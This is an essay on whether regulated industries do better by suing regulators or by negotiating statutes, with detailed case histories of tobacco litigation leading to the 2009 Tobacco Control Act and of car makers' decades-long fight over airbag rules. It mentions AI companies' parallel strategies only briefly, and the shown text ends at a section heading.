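# Suing Regulators or Negotiating Statutes: How Industries Have Fared, and What AI Companies Are Doing

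## The two strategies and how to judge their results

Companies that face regulation in the United States have two main options, to fight in court or to help legislators write a statute they can accept. Makers of cigarettes, cars, chemicals, nuclear reactors, vaccines and guns have all tried one or both. Tobacco companies spent decades in court before one of them helped negotiate a federal statute. AI companies are doing both at once. They contest lawsuits and some state laws in court, while bargaining over other state laws and campaigning for a federal law that would override them.

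Confrontational litigation means resisting rules or claims in court. Negotiated legislation means a statute whose terms the regulated companies helped shape and then publicly accepted. A statute does not meet this definition if the companies won changes to the bill and then sued over the result.

In confrontational litigation, a company can be the plaintiff or the defendant. As a plaintiff, it sues a government to void a law. It chooses the moment, the legal argument and often the court, and if it wins, the rule no longer applies, at least to that company. As a defendant, it contests a claim instead of settling. Someone else, perhaps an injured customer or an author whose books it copied, has chosen when and where to sue. The company risks damages and usually has to hand over internal documents before trial. The best it can hope for is a ruling that existing law does not cover what it did.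 AI companies are in both positions, and a good record in one is weak evidence of how they will do in the other.

### The legal tools

A company that wants to void a law usually sues before any official has applied the law to it. To bring this kind of suit, called a pre-enforcement challenge, it must show a credible threat that officials will enforce the law against it. Such cases can take years, so the company usually asks at the outset for a preliminary injunction, an order that blocks enforcement until the court decides the case. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the company must show that it will probably win, that it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favors it, and that the order serves the public interest. A preliminary injunction therefore rests partly on a prediction of who will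 win, and the final ruling can go the other way.

Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. It is express when Congress includes a clause in a statute to specify which state laws the statute displaces. It is implied when no clause settles the matter but a court concludes that the state law conflicts with the federal one, or that Congress meant only the federal government to regulate that field. A federal standard can be a floor, which lets states set stricter standards, or a ceiling, which does not. If Congress limits a pollutant to 10 units, a state may set a limit of 5 under a floor but not under a ceiling.

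Companies also bargain over what others can sue them for. A safe harbor protects a company that meets stated conditions, such as publishing a safety plan and following it, from liability. A liability shield is a statute that bars or caps damages claims against a company, and Congress can grant one without requiring anything in return.

### Why a company picks one or the other

*Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (Galanter, 1974) sorts litigants into two types. One-shotters, such as accident victims, seldom go to court and have a lot at stake when they do. Repeat players, such as insurance companies, have many similar cases and little at stake in any one of them, so they can consider the rule a court sets as well as the money. Galanter predicted that repeat players would settle cases likely to set unfavorable precedents, litigate those likely to set favorable ones, and lobby over the rules. In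 one of his examples, a car manufacturer sued by a dealer could rationally spend $40,000 of lawyers' time on a case it could have settled for $10,000, because the ruling would guide its dealings with every other dealer.

Galanter called his essay speculative, and some of his own material complicates its argument. He noted that insurance companies sometimes took large cases to trial that they should have settled, because settling would have endangered the careers of the staff responsible. *Do the Haves Still Come Out Ahead*, a later restatement of the theory, raises the concern that a repeat player who gives in too easily invites bigger demands next time, so a company may fight a case it expects to lose.

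A second theory, which DeShazo and Freeman call defensive preemption in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation* (2007), concerns when companies turn to Congress. They credit the idea to Elliott, Ackerman and Millian, who observed in 1985 that inconsistent state regulation could push industry to lobby for uniform federal law. Their evidence was the first significant federal air pollution laws, which the three traced partly to car makers and soft coal producers facing inconsistent and increasingly strict state laws.

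DeShazo and Freeman extended the argument to climate change. Once a few states act, companies face different costs in different places and ask Congress for a single standard that overrides the states. Environmental groups also ask for a national standard, because most states have done nothing. DeShazo and Freeman thought that US climate legislation would probably soon include a cap-and-trade scheme, a market in emission permits. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. The theory is better at predicting when industry will ask for a federal law than whether Congress will pass one.

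*A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* (Johnston, 2014) offers a rival explanation. It argues that older, heavily developed states drove the federal environmental laws of the late twentieth century. Those states were already moving toward regulation, and federal minimum standards for air quality gave them a competitive advantage over less developed states. On this account, industry's demand for uniformity explains less about why those laws passed.

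### When suing stops paying

Suppose a state passes a law that would cost a company $100 million to obey. A suit to void it would cost $10 million in legal fees, and the company's lawyers estimate a 40% chance of winning. If the suit had no other consequences, its expected cost would be the fees plus a 60% chance of having to obey the law anyway, or 10 + 0.6 × 100 = $70 million, which is $30 million less than the cost of complying.

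But legislators react to lawsuits. After a victory for the company, they may rewrite the law to meet the court's objection and toughen it while they are at it. After a defeat, they may decide that they have room to go further. Suppose a stricter statute would cost the company $250 million. Write *p* for the chance of winning, *v* for the chance that a victory brings the stricter statute, and *d* for the chance that a defeat does. In millions of dollars, the expected cost of suing is

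10 + *p* × *v* × 250 + (1 − *p*) × [*d* × 250 + (1 − *d*) × 100].

| Chance of a stricter statute (invented) | Expected cost of suing | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|
| None | $70 million | $100 million |
| 20% after a defeat, none after a victory | $88 million | $100 million |
| 20% after a victory, none after a defeat | $90 million | $100 million |
| 20% either way | $108 million | $100 million |

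If the risk is the same after a victory and a defeat, suing stops paying once that risk passes about 16%.

If legislators offer a negotiated version that would cost the company $60 million, then even with no risk of a stricter statute, suing is better only if the chance of winning is above 50%. If that risk is 20% whether the company wins or loses, even a suit it was certain to win would cost an average of 10 + 0.2 × 250 = $60 million, the same as the deal.

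Delay, however, can make suing more attractive. If a preliminary injunction suspended the law during the case, and the delay were worth $15 million to the company on average, the expected cost of suing in the table's last row would fall from $108 million to $93 million, and a weak case would once again be worth bringing.

The same calculation determines the most a company should pay for a deal, which depends on what would happen without one. Philip Harter, the lawyer who did most to develop negotiation between agencies and the parties they regulate, called this the "default option". *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) recounts that an official at the table could explain what the agency would probably do if the talks failed, so that everyone knew the alternative to a deal. In the example, a company that can sue at an expected cost of $70 million will refuse any deal that costs more. Once the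 risk of a stricter statute raises that expected cost to $108 million, the company should accept any deal that costs less than obeying the existing law.

### Four questions for every case

Outcomes can be compared across industries on four points: what the companies gave, what they got, whether the rule lasted, and whether it made anything safer.

The terms of the bargain answer the first two. Companies may pay money, accept new duties or drop their opposition to a bill in return for a ceiling, a safe harbor, a liability shield or an end to lawsuits. For the third, a rule is durable if it is still in force and enforced after court challenges and a change of government. For the fourth, a rule is safety-relevant if it requires someone to act in a way that lowers the chance or severity of serious harm and that an outsider can check. A duty to fit a guard to a machine meets this test, but a duty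 to take safety seriously does not, because no outsider could tell whether the company had complied.

A rule can pass one of the last two tests and fail the other. A statute that only blocks lawsuits can last for decades without requiring anything of anyone, and a court can strike down a strict, checkable rule the first time it is challenged. Where a company sued and won, the rule did not last, and the effect on safety depends on what replaced it.

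### Why outcomes alone mislead

Companies tend to negotiate when they expect to lose in court, so comparing the results of lawsuits and negotiations can mislead. Suppose a company faces ten state laws, five of them legally weak. It sues over the weak five and wins every time, and it negotiates over the other five, which a court would have upheld. Lawsuits would seem to overturn laws and negotiation to preserve them, but only because the laws differed from the start. It is safer to compare what a company ended up with to what it faced just before it chose a strategy, though even that requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise.

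The closest thing to a measurement comes from the rules that agencies write to carry out statutes. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency convenes a committee of regulated firms, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff to agree on a proposed rule, which the agency then puts out for public comment as usual. Supporters promised faster rules and fewer lawsuits. In *Assessing Consensus*, Coglianese (1997) tested both promises on all 35 negotiated rules that federal agencies had completed, looking most closely at the twelve from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA).

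Coglianese first needed to know how often ordinary rules were challenged in court. Officials and scholars had repeated for years that 80% of EPA rules ended up there. He traced the figure to speeches by William Ruckelshaus, a former head of the agency, and found no analysis behind it. Using court dockets, he calculated a rate of 26% for 1987 to 1991. For significant rules under the Clean Air Act and the main hazardous waste statute, the rate from 1980 to 1991 was 35%, or 77 of 220 rules. Of the EPA's twelve negotiated rules, six (50%) were challenged in court. Negotiation also saved little time. The twelve rules took 1,013 days on average, compared with 1,108 days for a set of substantial EPA rules that two earlier researchers had timed, and the difference disappeared once Coglianese added three negotiated rules that were still unfinished.

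Six challenges to twelve negotiated rules are not enough to show that negotiation provokes lawsuits. If the true rate of challenge were 35%, chance alone would produce six or more about one time in five. The count does cast doubt on a Clinton administration review that reported negotiation had cut the rate to 20%. At that rate, six or more challenges would occur about one time in fifty.

The selection problem applies here too, though the agency did most of the choosing. If the EPA had negotiated only its most contentious rules, a high rate of lawsuits would not show that negotiation had failed. Coglianese argued that the bias ran the other way, because the standard advice was to negotiate only where success looked likely, and two rules for which the EPA rejected or abandoned negotiation both ended up in court. He also compared major rules, roughly those costing the economy more than $100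 million a year. Challengers sued over three of the four negotiated ones, compared with 57% of major rules under the two statutes.

Some of the challengers had taken part in the negotiations, and others had not. The Safe Buildings Alliance, an asbestos industry group, signed a limited consensus statement on asbestos in schools, then sued over the final rule and lost. The negotiators of a rule on wood furniture coatings agreed to list certain chemicals as "of potential concern", and three chemical trade associations that had no seat on the committee sued over the list.

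Harter replied that Coglianese's research was badly flawed. According to the summary in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000), he argued that Coglianese had used the wrong start and end dates and had counted an abandoned negotiation as completed. Harter calculated that negotiation, measured properly, cut rulemaking time by about 32%. He also maintained that none of the rules challenged in court reflected the participants' proposed consensus, and he blamed the challenges on the EPA's departures from the deal or on parts of the rule that nobody had negotiated. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese rejected all of this and accused Harter of disregarding basic standards of empirical research.

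For companies weighing a statute, the dispute over dates matters little, but the dispute over lawsuits matters more. The furniture case counts against Harter because the outsiders challenged something the negotiators had agreed on. His point still holds for some of the other suits. For example, a water suppliers' association that had sat on one committee sued over a monitoring procedure that was not in the proposed rule. A deal can fail because the government changes the text afterwards or because someone who never signed it sues.

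Suing and bargaining also overlap. Coglianese found that judges decided only 29% of 322 challenges to EPA rules filed in the federal appeals court in Washington between 1979 and 1990, while the parties voluntarily dropped 47%, often after settlement talks. Wagner's later paper, *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, similarly found that courts had reviewed only 8% of the EPA's 90 rules on toxic air emissions.

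Defenders of negotiation cite the opinions of people who took part. Freeman and Langbein report interviews with more than 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules. On a scale from −5 to +5, their average overall rating was 2.1, and a follow-up found negotiators more satisfied than people who had worked on ordinary rules. The researchers did not try to judge whether the rules were objectively better. Coglianese measured how long rules took and how many lawsuits followed, so neither side measured whether the negotiated rules left the air or water cleaner.

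## Tobacco: decades in court, then a statute that one company helped to negotiate

Smokers began suing cigarette makers in 1954, soon after studies linked smoking to lung cancer, but the companies paid almost nothing for the next four decades. *A Sociolegal History of the Tobacco Tort Litigation* (Rabin, 1992) describes two waves of suits, in the 1950s and the 1980s, in which the companies made each case as expensive as possible and never offered a settlement. J. Michael Jordan, a lawyer for R.J. Reynolds, wrote in an internal memo that the company had won by making the other side spend all its money.

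Galanter's theory predicts that a repeat player would behave this way. Any one smoker's claim might have been cheap to settle, but tens of millions of Americans smoked, and each payment would have invited more claims. When a case reached trial, the companies blamed the smoker for taking a known risk. Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting blame on the tobacco victim*, call the industry's litigation record from the 1950s to the mid-1990s nearly perfect.

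Congress strengthened this defense. In 1965 it required a health warning on cigarette packs and, in return, barred states and cities from controlling cigarette advertising. Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks (2009) argue in *Compromise or Capitulation?* that the companies gained more than they lost, because they could also use the label as a defense against smokers who sued. They make a similar argument about the 1970 law that banned cigarette advertisements from television and radio. Broadcasters had been required to balance the advertisements with free anti-smoking messages, which were hurting sales, and the messages disappeared along with the advertisements.

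The labeling law helped cigarette makers again in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992). A jury had awarded $400,000 to the husband of Rose Cipollone, a smoker who died of lung cancer. It was the first time a jury had ordered a cigarette maker to pay damages. The Supreme Court held that the 1969 version of the law preempted claims that companies should have given stronger warnings, a reading the National Academies describe as broad. The fraud claims survived, but the family's lawyers had spent far more than the award and dropped the case.

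### What the documents changed

In 1994 newspapers and members of Congress obtained thousands of pages of internal papers belonging to the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. A paralegal, Merrell Williams, had copied them while sorting files for the company's legal defense. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel had written that nicotine is addictive. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies had told Congress under oath that they believed it was not.

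That May, Mississippi sued the companies for what it had spent on treating sick smokers, and most other states followed. Blaming smokers for their choice worked less well when the plaintiff was a state rather than a smoker. The states could also afford a long case, and their lawyers obtained millions more pages of documents. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies, broke with the others and settled with several states in 1996.

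In June 1997 the other large companies agreed with state attorneys general on a draft national settlement. They would pay $368 billion over 25 years, restrict their marketing and accept regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In return, the states would drop their suits, and a new law would ban class actions and cap what the companies could owe smokers in any year. Michael Moore, Mississippi's attorney general, called it "the most historic public health agreement in history", a line that opens Quinn (2012), in *Does Mass Product Tort Litigation Facilitate or Hinder Social Legislative Reform?*

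Only Congress could cap private claims or give the FDA new powers, so the deal needed a statute. Senator John McCain's bill raised the price to about $516 billion and gave the companies less protection from lawsuits. They withdrew their support in April 1998 and spent about $40 million on advertising against the bill. In June, 57 senators voted to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill died.

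The companies then negotiated with the states again. Under the Master Settlement Agreement of November 1998, 46 states dropped their claims in return for an estimated $206 billion over the first 25 years, according to the American Museum of Tort Law's *Taking on Big Tobacco*. The payments continue for as long as the companies sell cigarettes. The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters, branded clothing and other marketing likely to attract children, and closed their lobbying group, the Tobacco Institute. The agreement did not protect them from suits by individual smokers. It also left out FDA regulation, as Reason's *The Long Wait for FDA-Approved Cancer Sticks* points out, and brought the states far less money than the 1997 draft.

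Smokers bore much of the cost. Four other states had already settled for about $40 billion, which brought the total to roughly $246 billion, or $9.8 billion a year. Americans bought about 23 billion packs in 1998, so the annual cost was about 43 cents a pack. Within days of the agreement, the leading companies raised their prices by 45 cents. The states also gained a financial interest in the companies' survival, because the payments rise and fall with cigarette sales. They later passed laws requiring small manufacturers that had not signed to put money in escrow, to keep those firms from undercutting the signatories.

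### A win against the FDA and a loss to the Justice Department

The companies also sued the FDA. In 1996 the agency had issued a rule against selling cigarettes to minors and advertising to them, on the theory that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that if the FDA had authority over cigarettes, it would have to ban them, since it had found them dangerous. But Congress had passed six tobacco laws since 1965, including the labeling laws that had protected the companies in smokers' lawsuits, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority concluded that Congress could not have meant to give the FDA that authority.

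The Justice Department had sued the major companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written for organized crime. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled in August 2006, drawing heavily on the internal documents, that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about smoking and were likely to continue. The financial consequences were small because an appeals court had ruled in 2005 that the law did not allow the government to make the companies surrender $280 billion in past profits, as it had wanted. Kessler did order them to stop calling cigarettes "light" and to publish corrective statements, the first of which ran in newspapers in November 2017.

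### The Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act

After the 2000 ruling, the FDA could regulate tobacco only if Congress passed a new law. Members of Congress first introduced the bill that became the 2009 Act in 2003–04, reusing ideas from the failed 1997 settlement. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*, the bill's sponsors tried to balance the interests of public health groups and Philip Morris, the market leader. Versions passed the Senate in 2004 and the House in 2008. The final bill passed the Senate 79–17 and the House 307–97, and President Obama signed it in June 2009. Reynolds and Lorillard, the next largest cigarette makers, opposed it.

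Philip Morris had been preparing for years. *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, a study of the company's internal documents, cites a presentation from 1999, when the industry was still fighting the FDA in court, that called it desirable to "work with regulators" on unsettled scientific questions. Glantz and colleagues found a 1998 company paper that proposed leaving it to the government to inform smokers about the risks, which they read as a plan to shift liability. They add that the company had begun a program in 1996 to restore its reputation.

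The Act requires companies to pay for their own regulation through fees. *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products* (Sheikh and Green, 2021) puts these at $712 million a year. Companies must also register their factories, report ingredients and harmful chemicals, and hand over research on health effects. Cigarettes may not have fruit, candy or spice flavors, though menthol is exempt. Products on sale on February 15, 2007 could stay on the market. A new product needs the FDA's permission, which a company usually gets by showing either that the product is substantially equivalent to an older one or that selling it is "appropriate for the protection of public health". The Act also ordered the FDA to reissue its 1996 rule almost unchanged, which it did in 2010, ten years after the industry's victory in *Brown & Williamson*.

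In return, Congress limited what the FDA may do. The agency cannot ban all cigarettes, cut nicotine to zero, make tobacco available only by prescription, or bar a whole category of shops from selling cigarettes in person. Before setting a product standard, the agency must consider whether companies can technically meet it and whether it would create a black market. Glantz and colleagues warned that these conditions would give the companies grounds for years of lawsuits.

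The Act bars states from setting their own standards for what goes into a cigarette, but it lets them restrict sales more tightly than federal law does, or ban them.

### Did the Act protect the market leader?

Philip Morris's rivals thought the bill favored it, and some people called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". A Reynolds spokesman told Convenience Store News, in *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*, that it was the most anti-competitive bill Congress had passed in decades. A company with a small share needs to advertise and launch new brands to catch up, and the Act made both harder. Marlboro already had its customers and shelf space. A tobacco analyst said in NBC News' *Cigarette makers split as tobacco wars resume* that Reynolds did not want Camel to be stuck at 10% of the market. Scientific applications also cost less per pack for a company that sells more packs. Even Glantz and colleagues,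 who wanted stricter regulation, agreed that any FDA law would tend to favor Philip Morris by preserving the status quo.

However, the fees depend on how much each company sells, so the leader pays the most. The 1998 settlement had already restricted advertising, and cigarette brands seldom changed rank even before 2009. Philip Morris had about half of the US cigarette market when the Act passed and still had a little under half in 2024. That fits the rivals' prediction, but it is also roughly what one would have expected without the Act.

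The serious competition came from e-cigarettes, which the FDA did not regulate as tobacco until 2016. Associated Press reporter Perrone (2026) found in *FDA's tobacco center just drafted new rules* that the agency has since authorized vaping products from only five companies and rejected millions of applications. Yet shops sell unauthorized vapes openly, and by some estimates disposable Chinese devices make up 80% of US sales. Review before sale protects established companies only if regulators enforce it. Critics similarly say that state AI safety laws favor the largest companies.

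### What became of the Act's main rules

Reynolds, Lorillard and several smaller companies sued over the Act within months, and a federal appeals court upheld most of it in 2012. Philip Morris stayed out of that case, so the Act counts as negotiated legislation for that company, though its chief executive had told Congress that the company had First Amendment reservations about parts of the bill.

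The Act required every cigarette pack to carry color pictures of the effects of smoking on the top half of its front and back. As of December 2026, no pack in the United States has to carry them. The FDA issued its first set in 2011, and a federal appeals court in Washington struck it down in 2012 because the agency had not shown that the pictures would reduce smoking. The FDA then took more than seven years to propose another set, and it acted when it did partly because health groups had sued over the delay.

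The second rule, from 2020, changed the stated aim from cutting smoking to informing the public. It also replaced seven of the nine warnings that Congress had written and added two more, for a total of eleven. Reynolds and others sued in Texas. They won in 2022 on free-speech grounds and lost on appeal in 2024, then argued that the FDA had no power to require more than nine warnings. In August 2026, Judge Willett agreed in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration* (2026) that they would probably win on this point, because he read the nine warnings in the statute as a limit. The rule remains on hold.

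Philip Morris brought its own case in Georgia in December 2024. In 2025 the judge threw out the whole rule because the FDA had not disclosed important data during the public comment period, though he rejected the company's other arguments. *Philip Morris Urges 11th Circ. To Affirm FDA Rule Toss* (Caulder, 2026) reports that the company asked an appeals court in April 2026 to uphold that ruling. Philip Morris, which backed the Act, is therefore in court against a requirement Congress wrote into it. The FDA could answer the Texas objection by issuing a new rule with only the nine original warnings, but it would have to start the process again.

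Menthol cigarettes make up more than a third of US cigarette sales. The Act left the FDA free to ban them, and the agency proposed a ban in 2022. It received 175,000 comments, and researchers at Rutgers University found that 97% were form letters opposing the ban, according to The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026). Nearly half used the same language as campaigns run by Reynolds or by Altria, Philip Morris's parent company. The Biden administration postponed the ban indefinitely in April 2024, citing the volume of comments, and the Trump administration withdrew it in 2025.

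The letters alone were probably not decisive. Agencies usually weigh the substance of comments rather than their number, and 2024 was an election year in which President Biden needed the votes of Black Americans. About 80% of Black smokers use menthol. Some of the civil rights and police groups that lobbied against the ban had taken tobacco money. Massachusetts and California have gone further than the FDA and banned sales of menthol cigarettes. In December 2022 the Supreme Court rejected Reynolds's request to block California's law.

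The FDA's capacity to enforce the Act has also weakened. In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced 3,500 job cuts at the FDA, and days later it removed Brian King, the head of the agency's tobacco center. In May 2026 the FDA published guidance that allows companies to sell some e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches before it has finished reviewing them. Perrone reported that some of the officials who enforce the vaping rules learned of the guidance the night before. A department spokesman said the policy would protect young people and support adults who want to stop smoking. King told Perrone that it would benefit the largest tobacco companies, because they can afford applications detailed enough to qualify.

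Commissioner Marty Makary resigned days after the guidance appeared. The tobacco center got a permanent director in September (Perrone, *FDA fills four senior roles*, 2026), and the agency got another acting commissioner in December. The fees that fund the center have stayed at $712 million since 2019, with no adjustment for inflation. E-cigarette makers pay none of them.

Both sides have gone to court over the FDA's review of products before sale. Pediatricians, parents and health groups sued in July 2026 to overturn the new guidance, according to Law360's *Parents, Docs Sue FDA Over E-Cig Enforcement Guidance*. Subsidiaries of Altria and Reynolds are challenging the review rule itself. They argue that the agency takes years longer than the law allows while illegal products fill shops, according to Law360's *RJ Reynolds Wants In On Suit Over FDA Vape Review Rule*.

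### How much of the fall in smoking the law can claim

Surveys by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that 42.4% of American adults smoked in 1965, 24.1% in 1998, 20.6% in 2009 and 11.6% in 2022. Among high school students, the rate fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 19.5% in 2009 and 3.8% in 2021. The adult rate fell by about 0.3 percentage points a year between the 1998 settlement and the 2009 Act, and by about 0.7 points a year from 2009 to 2022.

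The Act's timing makes it look more effective at reducing smoking than it was. In April 2009, two months before it became law, the federal cigarette tax rose by 62 cents a pack. E-cigarettes then attracted many people who might otherwise have smoked, and 10.9 million adults were using them by 2019. Pictures on packs, a menthol ban and a limit on nicotine never took effect, so they cannot explain any of the decline in smoking. The flavors that the Act did ban had a tiny share of the cigarette market.

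Higher prices probably did more to reduce smoking. Economists commonly estimate that a 10% rise in price cuts cigarette consumption by 3% to 5%. A pack cost a little over $2 in 1998, so the 45-cent increase that followed the settlement would have cut consumption by roughly 6% to 10%. The 2009 tax, on packs that cost between $4 and $5, would have cut it by a further 4% to 8%. Each estimate covers a single increase, and many states also raised their own taxes.

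Rabin's *Tobacco Control Strategies*, written before the Act passed, gives most of the credit for the decline to public information, clean-air rules and taxes, and rates litigation and advertising controls as less successful. That ranking probably understates the effect of litigation, since the settlement raised prices and paid for a national anti-smoking campaign.

### Did the decades in court pay off?

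Fighting every claim worked for the companies for a long time. The Master Settlement Agreement came 44 years after the first smoker's suit. In between, the companies paid almost no damages, while Americans went from smoking about 400 billion cigarettes a year to a peak of 640 billion in 1981. When the companies settled, they could pass most of the cost on to smokers.

The other reading is that fighting in court produced the evidence that ended the companies' run of wins. Lawsuits forced them to search, sort and hand over their files, and the most damaging leak came from a man hired to help with the defense. The documents made the state suits and the racketeering verdict possible. Engstrom and Rabin (2020) compare tobacco with the opioid cases and argue that injury suits can, under certain conditions, help bring about wider regulation. Tobacco is their best example.

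The documents weakened the companies' position, but less than this reading suggests. The 1997 draft would have cost them $368 billion and put them under FDA regulation. By walking away from Congress, they settled for much less and avoided FDA regulation for another eleven years, though they lost the cap on damages. They fared worse only compared with a world in which the files had stayed secret. Settling early might have kept the files secret, but it would also have invited claims from millions of other smokers. On balance, the years in court seem to have helped the companies and badly harmed smokers.

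Philip Morris turned to Congress only after the courts had become dangerous for it, so its records in litigation and negotiation come from different circumstances and need to be compared with caution. The four main episodes compare as follows.

| Episode | What the companies gave | What they got | Did it last? | Did it make anything safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to settle, 1954 to mid-1990s | Legal fees, and eventually their files | Almost no damages | About 40 years | No |
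| Master Settlement Agreement, 1998 | $206 billion over 25 years and limits on marketing | An end to the states' suits | Yes | Yes, mainly through higher prices |
| *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*, 2000 | Legal fees | Freedom from FDA regulation | Until 2009 | No, it removed limits on sales to minors |
| The 2009 Act | Fees, disclosure and review of new products | A guarantee that the FDA cannot ban cigarettes | The statute has, but its picture warnings never took effect | Somewhat, through limits on flavors and youth marketing |

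Glantz and colleagues thought the health groups had settled for too little. The sponsors had worked out the basic terms years earlier, when Republicans looked likely to stay in power. By June 2009 Democrats controlled Congress and the White House, and an appeals court had just upheld the racketeering ruling. The health groups now had better prospects without a deal, but they did not reopen the terms.

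## Car makers: lawsuits over airbags, bargains over emissions

Car makers resisted federal airbag rules for about twenty years, in court and through sympathetic administrations, but eventually lost. They also sued over greenhouse gas rules, lost sooner, and then struck a bargain with federal and California officials. The airbag requirement is still in force, but the emissions bargain lasted only slightly longer than the administration that made it.

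### The 1966 Act and the first airbag rule

Before 1966 the federal government set no general safety standards for cars. According to *Safety Sells* (Albaum 2005), the usual view was that drivers caused almost every crash and that manufacturers already made cars as safe as they could. Albaum had been an officer of an insurance company that campaigned for airbags, and he does not claim to be neutral.

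The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, which passed Congress unanimously, gave a new agency, later named the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the power to set standards for new cars. The standards had to be practicable and objective and meet a need for safety. No state could set a different standard for the same aspect of a car's performance. But under a separate clause, a company that met a federal standard could still be held liable in an injury suit for a badly designed car.

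Standard 208, issued in 1967, required seat belts, but few people wore them. NHTSA turned to passive restraints, such as airbags and automatic belts attached to the door, which protect occupants without any action on their part. The revised standard limited the forces on a test dummy in a 30 mph crash into a barrier and let companies choose the equipment. It set a deadline of August 1975 for full passive protection in every new car.

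Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers sued to block the rule before it took effect. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), they told a federal appeals court that only an airbag could meet the limits. The court accepted that NHTSA had enough evidence to require passive restraints, but it threw out most of the rule because the agency had not described the test dummy precisely enough for the test to be objective. NHTSA had already conceded that differences between dummies could distort the results. It later wrote to Senator Warren Magnuson that the dummy had become its principal focus.

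The ruling left in place one interim option, the ignition interlock, which prevented a car from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Lee Iacocca, then at Ford, had championed it, and NHTSA had proposed it after Ford officials met President Nixon. Most companies fitted it to their 1974 models. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned it in 1974, although safety advocates estimated that it might save 10,000 lives a year. Congress also gave itself a veto over later restraint standards.

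### A repeal that failed in court

In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, suspended the passive-restraint requirement. He thought the technology feasible but expected the public to resist it, and he proposed a trial of up to 500,000 cars. His successor, Brock Adams, dropped the trial within months and ordered passive restraints in all new cars by the 1984 model year. NHTSA estimated at the time that the restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year.

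The Reagan administration, which had promised relief to a struggling car industry, repealed the requirement in 1981. NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars, but the companies now planned to put automatic belts, a cheap way to comply, in about 99%. Owners could easily detach most of those belts permanently, so the agency said it could no longer count on the rule to improve safety.

This time an insurer sued, and the car makers' trade association defended the government. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that the repeal was arbitrary. All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered simply requiring airbags. The trade association had argued that judges should treat a repeal as leniently as a decision not to issue a rule. The Court disagreed, because an agency that abandons a settled rule has to explain why.

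The next secretary, Elizabeth Dole, issued a compromise in July 1984. Companies would have to fit passive restraints to 10% of their cars built after September 1, 1986, then 25%, then 40%, and to every car from September 1989. The requirement would lapse if states with two-thirds of the population required people to wear seat belts under laws that met federal criteria. Car makers generally objected to linking the requirement to state laws, but they liked seat-belt laws and now had a strong reason to lobby for them.

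Many states passed such laws, but the two-thirds target was not met. Albaum attributes this to insurers and safety groups, which worked to keep most of the laws from meeting the federal criteria. Those laws were also weaker, because police usually could not stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Even so, the share of drivers wearing belts in a survey of 19 cities rose from 14% in 1984 to 51% in 1991.

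The rule also gave companies extra credit for airbags, and Ford and the insurers' research institute jointly supported extending that credit. Buyers soon wanted airbags. In March 1990 two Chryslers with airbags collided head-on in Culpeper, Virginia, and both drivers walked away. Chrysler featured the crash in its television ads. About 27% of new cars had a driver's airbag that year, and almost all did by 1995.

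Congress settled the matter in December 1991 with a transportation funding law that required airbags for the driver and front passenger. By then the manufacturers, which had fought airbags, were competing to sell them. They objected that the law required a specific technology rather than a level of performance, but they did not object to its aim, and they won an easier timetable.

### Lives saved, and the cost of waiting

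NHTSA estimated that airbags had saved 11,347 drivers and 2,620 front passengers by January 2004, and later estimated that frontal airbags had saved about 50,000 lives through 2017. But the companies had been right that airbags could also kill people. By January 2004 airbags had killed 133 people, 41 of them children, mostly in low-speed crashes. Until the late 1990s passenger airbags killed more children than they saved.

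The economist William Nordhaus told the department in 1984 that waiting for a trial program or for state belt laws would cost $5 billion to $14 billion. His figure relied on NHTSA's estimates of the benefits, which proved too high. The agency had assumed that airbags alone would cut deaths by 20% to 40%, but it later measured a 14% reduction for drivers.

In 1984 the department expected airbags in every car to save between 3,780 and 8,630 lives a year. Scaling those figures down to the measured 14% gives about 2,600 to 3,000. Each year of delay eventually means losing a full year of that benefit, so the 14 years between the original 1975 deadline and the 1989 one would have led to roughly 36,000 to 42,000 deaths. The true figure is probably lower, because early airbags might have worked less well and companies might have found a way to use belts instead.

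The Chrysler suit directly caused little of that delay. NHTSA pushed its 1975 deadline back by a year, and the later setbacks came from Coleman's suspension and the 1981 repeal.

### How a compromise protected Honda

In 1992 Alexis Geier drove her 1987 Honda Accord into a tree. She was seriously injured despite wearing her seat belt, and she sued Honda because the car had no airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court ruled against her by five votes to four.

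The 1966 Act did not expressly bar her claim, since it preserved injury suits. But the majority held that the suit conflicted with the 1984 rule. In that rule, Dole's department had deliberately let companies choose among devices and phase them in, partly to avoid another public revolt like the one over interlocks. A jury that held Honda liable for leaving out an airbag would in effect have required one in every similar car. The dissenters read the standard as a minimum that companies were free to exceed.

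A standard that gives companies a choice can therefore block injury claims even when the statute expressly preserves them. But in *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), the Court allowed a suit over a lap-only belt, although the federal standard had given Mazda a choice of belts, because preserving that choice had not been a significant aim of the regulation.

### Did defeats in court turn the regulator away from rules?

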